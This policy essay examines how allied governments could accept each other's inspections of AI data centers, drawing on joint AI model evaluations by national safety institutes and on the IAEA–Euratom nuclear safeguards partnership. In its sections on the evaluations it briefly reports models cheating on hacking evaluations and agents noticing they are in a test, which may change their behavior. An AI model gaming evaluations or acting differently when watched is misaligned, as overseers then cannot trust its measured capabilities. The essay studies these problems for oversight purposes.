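Allied governments are not known to inspect AI data centers together, but their AI institutes have tested AI models together since 2024. In these tests, a tester gives a model questions or tasks and scores what it does, which does not show whether a data center's doors are locked or its chips are in their racks.

Joint model testing gives governments experience in examining the same thing and comparing their conclusions, and that experience applies to data-center inspections. In one way, models are easier to compare than buildings, because several institutes can test the same model in the same week and keep a full record of what it did, whereas a badly vetted contractor may be gone before a second inspector arrives. If institutes still reach different results, allies should find out why before they recognize each other's data-center inspections.

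### The American and British tests

In April 2024 the British and American AI Safety Institutes signed an agreement to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange experts, according to UK AISI. (The British institute has since become the AI Security Institute, and the American one has become CAISI.)

US AISI and UK AISI first worked together on testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a joint evaluation before the model's release on October 22, 2024, though they published the results four weeks after the release. The evaluation was joint only in a loose sense. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" in parallel and shared the results. The tests covered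 biology, cyberattacks, software and safety, but the published account gave only the American results for biology.

US AISI and UK AISI also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on December 5, 2024, and published the results 13 days later in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

The joint testing was information sharing with some features of a joint inspection. Neither institute is known to have dropped a test because the other had run it. No government approval depended on the results, so neither country had to decide whether to accept the other's conclusions.

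In July 2026 the two institutes tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and this time published a single set of scores. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model on average reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes present every score as joint work, so outsiders cannot tell who ran which test. If they divided the tests, each relied on the other's work, which they are not known to have done in 2024. But outsiders cannot tell from a single set of scores whether the institutes would have agreed working separately.

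### One model, three scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes provides better evidence on agreement. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot to compare their methods, in which all three tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that two of the three tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

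On a set of grade-school math problems, the same model scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same eight examples. The teams shared their code and records and found two causes for the gap. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of an answer. After they fixed these differences, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

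The second test measured reading comprehension and included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The British gave basic instructions and got a score of 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporeans added four examples and got 77.5. The Americans had the model reason step by step, spent time refining their instructions, and got 82.7.

Plain instructions are a sensible way to test how a model performs for an ordinary user, and refined ones are a sensible way to test the most it can do. But if the allies had agreed that any model scoring above 80 needed extra safeguards, this model would have needed them under the American test but not under the other two. Attack tests on data centers would have the same problem, since a team with a month and the building plans will get further than a team with a day and no plans.

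### Graders, translations and national laws

The network's second exercise, led by Singapore in February 2025, tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Some prompts asked for help committing crimes or invading someone's privacy. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes checked its judgments.

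The AI judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human graders found 81 unacceptable, and the AI judge flagged only 41 of those. Across the exercise, the AI judge's most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

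The human graders disagreed with each other too. One model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement. The French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, but the English grader did not. A clearer guideline might have settled that case, but it would not have helped with a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which was meant to test respect for copyright. The poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the Canadian institute considered the prompt invalid.

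Translation was another problem. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy", so the two models did not receive the same request in both languages. Still, Vij and colleagues found that when the verdicts in English and another language differed, the model's answers also differed in more than 80% of cases, and the graders' subjectivity was a smaller problem.

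### Testing agents

In July 2025 the network tested AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

In the fraud and leak tests, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. This time the institutes used two AI judges, one of which disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The institutes caution against comparing these results directly with the previous exercise, but agents were clearly hard to grade.

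Some cases were also hard for people to grade. For example, graders had to decide whether an agent leaked sensitive information if it sent a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some graders chose pass or fail anyway, while others marked such cases as impossible to assess. One model's safe-behavior rate in English was 57.1% in the Canadian analysis and 60% in the French analysis, perhaps because the two institutes counted unclear cases differently.

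For the hacking tests, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two other models on two sets of puzzles. They agreed on a basic setup with ten attempts at each puzzle, then each changed different settings to see which affected the results. In the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not others. Two inspectors who each let it try one of those puzzles once could easily report opposite results without either making a mistake. Repeating the test helps, but going from five attempts to ten reduced the uncertainty very little.

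Some failures came from the tests themselves. The instructions for one puzzle named the wrong file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. About 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's showed signs of a technical fault, such as a missing file or an unresponsive service. A more capable model could probably have worked around these faults, but an inspector who saw only the final score would have attributed every failure to the model.

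The institutes also varied the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more or less random. A higher temperature hurt one model and had little effect on the other. Seah and colleagues name one model as the sensitive one in their detailed analysis and the other in their key findings. An ally that received only the key findings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models. This is a good argument for sharing full reports, as the American and European drug regulators do.

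Some agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity as instructed and advised people to use such simulations responsibly. A model that detects a test may behave differently during it, just as a repair station may during an announced visit.

### Who ran the tests

These exercises provide less evidence about agreement between institutes than the number of participants suggests. In the second exercise, and in the fraud and leak tests of the third, Singapore ran the main tests and most other members graded the answers. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the documented role of every member in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models too. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise, and the United States did not take part in the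 third.

Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, including some on phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether countries chose these roles or had no alternative. Canada is rich, so money alone probably does not explain the pattern.

When two graders agree about an answer, they show that they apply the same standard, but not that their institutes could each run the test and get that answer. Institutes did run a few tests independently. In the second exercise, for instance, Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia repeated the Mandarin ones, in slightly different computing environments. But the network's members are not known to have watched each other's evaluators at work, as observers do in the joint audits of drug inspectors. A country whose staff had only graded answers would have little evidence to convince an ally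 that it could inspect on its own.

### What the governments have agreed since

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise by the network after July 2025. But Singapore and South Korea continued as a pair, and in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) their institutes tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

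The network itself has concentrated on methods. In February 2026 it published eight points of consensus, including that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions the members had not settled, such as how flexible a report template should be and how much evaluators should disclose. Disclosure is risky because details that would let an ally check a test of biological weapons knowledge might also help someone build a weapon. Canada's institute has since argued for openness about methods, with exceptions for such dangerous material.

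The members completed their first common guidance in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators score every model by the same criteria, record all their settings, keep complete logs and check AI judges against human ones. It also recommends recording which company's servers ran the model, because the same model can perform differently on different services. With such records, the three institutes in the pilot would have found the cause of their math discrepancy much sooner.

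However, the guidance covers only automated tests that use existing sets of questions. It leaves out agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. Two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous. The members intend to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

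Governments have also made smaller agreements. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to collaborate on best practices and share research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security. As far as is known, neither these nor the 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States commits a government to accept another's test results. CAISI's 2026 agreements with AI developers could not do so either, because a contract between an American agency and a company does not bind other governments. Ministers from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, made a statement on frontier models, reported in September 2026, but ministerial statements do not normally bind governments as treaties do.

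### Poor inspectors or an unsettled method

Most of the disagreement in these exercises seems to come from unsettled methods. The pilot teams were competent enough to trace a gap in their math scores to a few lines of code and settings. Some errors were ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong file name and a mistranslated prompt, which training and a second reviewer should catch. But the exercises were not designed to measure the evaluators' skill, so some institutes could still be much weaker than others.

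A common protocol can standardize the settings, the number of attempts and how software reads an answer. With one, all three institutes could also have obtained the same reading comprehension score, but only after their governments had decided whether to measure the model's ordinary performance or the most it could do. That is a policy decision, which better training for evaluators would not settle.

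Differences in law are harder to resolve, because no protocol can make a Canadian grader treat a copyright that has expired in Canada as valid. Governments could accept each other's records of what a model did and judge it under their own laws, much as the FDA accepts an Irish inspector's factual findings but does not have to accept the Irish regulator's response to them.

The science of testing AI agents is still too immature for training or a protocol to ensure accurate results. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Two well-trained teams following the same instructions could both miss the cheating and agree on the wrong score.

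Inspectors would agree more easily on some data center checks than on others. Counting the encryption devices on a cable leaves little room for interpretation, so a shared checklist and some training should quickly make inspectors' results consistent. A test attack on the site's network is much more like an agent test, and its result depends on the attacker's tools, time and starting access. In the Zero Energy test, a setup error gave AISI's models extra access, and an ally would need to know about an error like that before comparing the result with its own.

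## What a recognition agreement for AI data centers could cover

Researchers have proposed that one state could rely on another's oversight of AI by trusting a foreign regulator, an international agency, or signed records from the chips themselves. None of these schemes is in operation, and most were designed for global use or for rival powers. Allies could still borrow from all of them, because accepting another state's check of a fence takes a very different amount of trust from accepting its check of a training run.

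### What each proposal would have a state accept

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to write international standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. In one version, the country would license every data center with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would have to account for the chips they bought, protect models from attackers, and report customers who trained frontier models. If Canada had a certificate, Britain would accept that the Canadian regulator was competent and leave oversight of the Alberta site to it.

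The FDA already judges foreign drug inspectorates in a similar way, though it makes the assessment itself. Certifying jurisdictions would also keep international inspectors out of the most advanced companies, where Trager and colleagues fear they would learn technical secrets. But Britain could learn little about one building in Alberta from a certificate for Canada, so it would probably want reports on the site as well.

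*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would harmonize countries' AI rules, monitor compliance and eventually send auditors into the largest data centers. Britain would then accept the agency's findings about a data center in Alberta, rather than Canada's findings. Belfield thinks a version made up of US allies, without China, is more likely than a global one.

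Both proposals use chips as the incentive. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export large quantities of the best chips to states that failed to comply with the agency's safeguards. This would give host states a strong reason to admit auditors, although Belfield expects that big importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent the restriction. The agreement would also take time to set up. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its model inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s.

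Two studies from 2025 focus on evidence rather than institutions. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem into four claims that a state has to prove: its declared models and outputs came from the computing it declared, those models pass the agreed tests, it has accounted for all the computing in its known data centers, and it has no hidden data centers. Good evidence for three claims is not enough, because a state that wanted to cheat would fake whichever claim was easiest.

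In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately make worst-case assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Allies might need less demanding verification. This research is mainly about computing, though, and an agreement on data centers would also have to cover physical security and staff.

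### Which checks suit recognition

The table shows one way Canada could share the work at the Alberta site with Britain, which worries about the model weights, and the United States, which worries about the chips. The intervals are only suggestions.

| Item | Relying state | Arrangement | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Both | Recognition | Every year |
| Staff vetting | Britain | Recognition, with an exception for staff near the weights | Every year and for new staff |
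| Chip inventory | United States | Joint inspection | Every quarter |
| Customer identity | United States | Direct checking of records | For each new customer |
| Network isolation | Britain | Recognition for equipment, direct checking for hidden connections | Every few months |
| Workload limits | Both | Joint trials | Every reporting period |

Perimeter inspections are the easiest to recognize because the perimeter changes slowly and a Canadian official who examines the fence learns little that would help anyone steal a model.

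Canada can vet its own citizens, as allies already do for defense work, but Britain cannot rely on a Canadian clearance to show that a technician does not work for Canadian intelligence. To address this, the SL5 draft's two-person rule could be adapted so that, in the rooms that contain the weights, one of the two people present has a British clearance and the other a Canadian one.

The two governments could count the chips together, since only Canada can get inspectors into the building and only the United States can obtain the sales records. A joint team could check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose 760 of the 100,000 chips were missing, roughly the number of H100s that counts as significant under the American rule on remote access. If the team checked about 390 serial numbers picked at random from the full list, it would have a 95% chance of choosing at least one missing chip.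 The team would also have to search for extra racks, because sampling from a list cannot reveal chips that were never on it.

The United States should check a data center's customers itself. The restrictions on customers come from American law, and Canada might object to enforcing that law, as Singapore has. American officials could check customers without entering the data center by making access to customer records a condition of the chip export license. Canada could help by confirming who owns the Canadian companies in those records.

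Inspection of network isolation needs to be divided between the two countries. Canadian inspectors can report reliably on the encryption devices. But one of Britain's concerns is that Canada itself might have access to the network, and a Canadian certificate can't rule that out. A British team should therefore look for hidden connections and conduct the attack test, with Canadian officials present if Canada wishes.

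Checks on workload limits are not ready for mutual recognition because the methods are unproven. Canadian and British teams could start by rerunning the same sample of declared jobs and comparing their results. If the results differed, the teams could work out why before a treaty depended on these methods.

### Evidence from the chips

Technical evidence could reduce how much Britain has to trust Canadian inspectors. In one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so the developer reveals very little.

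Scher and Thiergart see promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data center. The group could still run models that answer users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to read any code. This would suit a hall that the operator had promised to use only for running finished models.

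Other methods try to establish what the chips did. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that record the data passing between chips so that an analyst can compare it with the declared work. Sensors could measure power use for the same comparison. Some of these devices could be added to existing chips. The checks would often involve rerunning jobs in what Harack and colleagues call a mutually verified data center, which both governments trust not to leak the model. Britain and Canada could probably build a small one together more easily than rivals could.

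Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their methods are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so power sensors might not detect a restricted customer renting 760 H100s. Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers are much older measures and need the least preparation, but they may fail if a violation involves only a few loyal people.

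Allies such as Canada and Britain can sometimes accept weaker tools if both are trying to catch a dishonest operator, because the operator has fewer resources than the states these studies assume as opponents. This argument fails if Britain is worried about Canadian intelligence, because the opponent is then a capable state with legal power over the site.

Chip evidence also requires trust in whoever makes the chips. If an American company designed the chips and the software that signs their records, Britain would rely somewhat less on Canadian inspectors and more on that company and the US government, which regulates it. The US government might find this arrangement more attractive than the British government would.

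### How good the host's inspectors would have to be

An illustrative calculation shows how much a relying state has to know about the host's inspectors. Suppose Canada has inspected a site in Alberta, and Britain is deciding whether to send its own team. The extra inspection costs *c*. The site has a serious flaw with probability *p*, and Britain loses *L* if nobody detects it. The Canadians miss such a flaw with probability *h*, and the British team would miss a share *r* of the flaws the Canadians had missed.

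If Britain relies on Canada, its expected loss is p × L × h. If it sends a team, it pays c and its expected loss falls to p × L × h × r. Relying on Canada is therefore cheaper when:

c > p × L × h × (1 − r)

Suppose the extra inspection costs $2 million, the chance of a serious flaw is 5%, the loss is $1 billion and r is 10%. The right-hand side is $45 million multiplied by h, so relying on the Canadian inspection is cheaper only if the Canadians miss fewer than 4.4% of serious flaws. If the loss is $10 billion, the limit falls to 0.44%.

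Peer assessors could test whether the Canadians are that good by planting flaws, such as an undeclared cable or a badge issued to an unvetted contractor, and checking whether the inspectors find them. If the Canadians found all of 66 planted flaws, Britain could be 95% confident that their miss rate was below 4.4%. To show with the same confidence that it was below 0.44%, they would have to find all of 673. A single miss in the easier test would raise the number of planted flaws needed from 66 to 105. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, and several in one building would not be independent tests.

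An ordinary track record is much weaker evidence. If 5% of inspections involve a serious flaw, it would take about 1,320 inspections to encounter 66 flaws, or 66 years at 20 inspections a year. The buildings and the attackers would change completely in that time. Even then, Britain would not know how many flaws the Canadians had missed, because a missed flaw looks the same in the records as a clean site. Britain can learn from decades of good relations that Canada is honest and will probably report a theft, but not that its inspectors miss fewer than one serious flaw in 200.

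The result also depends heavily on r. If the British used the same checklist as the Canadians and missed 90% of the flaws the Canadians missed, relying on the Canadian inspection would be cheaper as long as the Canadians missed fewer than 40% of flaws. This is because the British visit would find little new, not because the Canadian inspection would be any better. Britain should then spend the $2 million on a different kind of test. EUCLEAK suggests that such shared blind spots are a real possibility.

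Each additional inspection team might also leak something. If a British visit had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing the $10 billion loss, its expected cost would rise by $10 million, and the acceptable Canadian miss rate would rise from 0.44% to about 2.7%.

These numbers support a ceiling like the one in the Common Criteria arrangement. Britain could rely on Canada alone where a failure would cost millions, but for the most valuable weights it should keep some check of its own, though not necessarily a full inspection. Suppose a partial check costs $200,000 and misses half of what the Canadians missed. If a failure would cost $1 billion, skipping the check would make sense only if the Canadian miss rate was below 0.8%.

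### How the IAEA uses Euratom's inspectors

Nuclear inspectors in Europe have used such a middle course for decades. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has had its own system since 1958 for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material from its intended use. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Europe needed the system largely because the United States, the main supplier, insisted that the material it exported stay traceable and in civilian use. The US government now wants much the same assurance about its chips.

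The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 then required the IAEA to check the same plants. Under the compromise in IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings and must take account of how effective Euratom's system is, but it also makes independent measurements.

At first this saved little work. At some plants the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom, just to watch Euratom's inspectors, and at others the two worked in joint teams. Thorstensen and Chitumbo estimate in *Safeguards in the European Union* that in 1990 the two organizations together took more than 600 samples for analysis when about half would have been enough. The organizations were even developing separate video surveillance systems. Joint inspections of data centers could easily duplicate work in the same way if each government insisted on repeating every measurement.

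In 1992 the organizations agreed on a "New Partnership Approach", based on the principle of "one job, one person". An inspector from either side could do a task for both, and they would share laboratories and equipment. The IAEA still had to reach its own conclusions, and its head, Hans Blix, told its board that anything "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks" would be unacceptable.

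Several practical measures made this possible. At ordinary reactors, a single inspector from either organization could carry out the quarterly visits between annual inventories. Euratom's inspectors could install and remove surveillance units, but the units were sealed, and the two organizations reviewed the results together. Under the 1973 agreement, Euratom tells the IAEA in advance which items it will inspect, so the IAEA can decide when to attend. Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers from the inspections the IAEA attends and its reports from the others.

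The IAEA's inspection effort in these countries fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200. At one German fuel plant, it fell from 450 to 65. Part of the overall drop came from the closure of two large facilities. Thorstensen and Chitumbo were also IAEA officials describing their own program. Still, the savings at individual plants were large, and the IAEA used some of the time saved for work in the former Soviet Union.

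In Alberta, Canadian inspectors could do most of the physical work. Britain would choose which racks to open and which nights' entry logs to examine, but only after the operator had declared what was there. It would also supply sealed cameras, receive the Canadians' working papers and attend a few visits. This is a form of reliance, but Britain would have its own evidence and would notice some Canadian mistakes.

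The comparison has limits. Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, so they are more independent of the country they inspect than Canadian inspectors would be in Canada. Nuclear material is also easier to measure than an AI workload. The 1973 agreement focused on declared material, and the IAEA gained wider powers only through an additional protocol, in force since 2004. Allies would similarly need a way to look for undeclared data centers.

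Using a partner's inspectors also makes surprise visits harder. Euratom has to take part in the IAEA's short-notice random inspections, but it gets only 24 to 48 hours' warning, so it keeps staff on standby. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin describes IAEA inspections without Euratom under their partnership as legally complex and advises caution. A data center treaty should therefore specify whether the relying state may inspect alone if the host's inspectors are unavailable.

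### Terms of an agreement

The 1973 agreement is also a useful starting point for drafting. It caps the IAEA's routine inspections at each plant, but only while Euratom keeps up its own inspections and reports. An AI agreement could cap British visits only while Canada does the same, which would give the operator a reason to want Canada's inspectorate to stay well staffed.

Confidentiality rules bar the IAEA from passing what it learns to any state, and it can study especially sensitive designs on Euratom's premises without taking copies away. British inspectors could likewise read the Alberta site's network plans in a room there and leave with only their findings. Britain could not verify that Canadian inspectors kept secrets from Canadian intelligence, so the treaty should deny those inspectors access to the model weights.

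States can object to individual IAEA inspectors, which is a sensible protection against spies. A state could also abuse this right to delay inspections, so the IAEA's board can step in after repeated refusals. A committee of the allies could do the same for data-center inspections.

Liability is harder to agree on. Under the 1973 agreement, the parties settle most claims for damage from inspections under international law. That could work if an inspector broke a cooling system. But Canada is unlikely to promise to pay Britain $1 billion whenever an honest inspector misses a flaw, since Canada would gain little from issuing the certificate. A realistic treaty might make the host pay for damage during an inspection and for deliberate concealment, and leave the relying state to bear the cost of honest mistakes. This is another reason for Britain to do the calculation above before it agrees to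 rely on another country's inspections.

Governments should notify their partners of an incident as soon as they suspect one. Euratom must send the IAEA a special report if it believes that nuclear material may have been lost in transit. Canada could have 24 hours to tell its partners once it had reason to think that somebody had copied weights or removed chips. The notice should name any component involved, because a vague warning can waste a lot of time, as the slow tracing of the ROCA flaw showed.

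The agreement needs a fast procedure and a slow one for suspending recognition. The IAEA's board can demand urgent action even while a dispute is under way. It can also act on a finding that the IAEA cannot verify where material went, without proof that anyone diverted it. Under a similar rule, Britain could immediately stop relying on the certificate for one site if the operator refused to open a room. Suspending recognition of all Canadian inspections should take longer and require evidence about the inspectorate. Arbitrators could handle other disputes, as they do under the 1973 agreement, where each side names two and those four choose a fifth.

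Any of these powers could be used for political ends. Trager and colleagues warn that states might use an inspection body to learn the secrets of leading AI companies, as some are believed to have done through the IAEA. A relying state might also reject certificates to gain leverage in a trade dispute, as President Trump did with Canadian aircraft. The treaty could require a state that refuses a certificate to identify the specific check that failed, and let experts from uninvolved members examine the evidence within a few days. If chips had a remote shutoff, several governments should have to approve its use. Baker and colleagues recommend this safeguard for verification tools that can also be used for enforcement.

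Tying chip exports to certificates would make host states cooperate, but it would also make a false failure more damaging and give weak inspectorates a reason to hide problems. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for chip exports but probably not sufficient. In that case, the United States could accept every Canadian certificate and still refuse to license chip exports to Canada.
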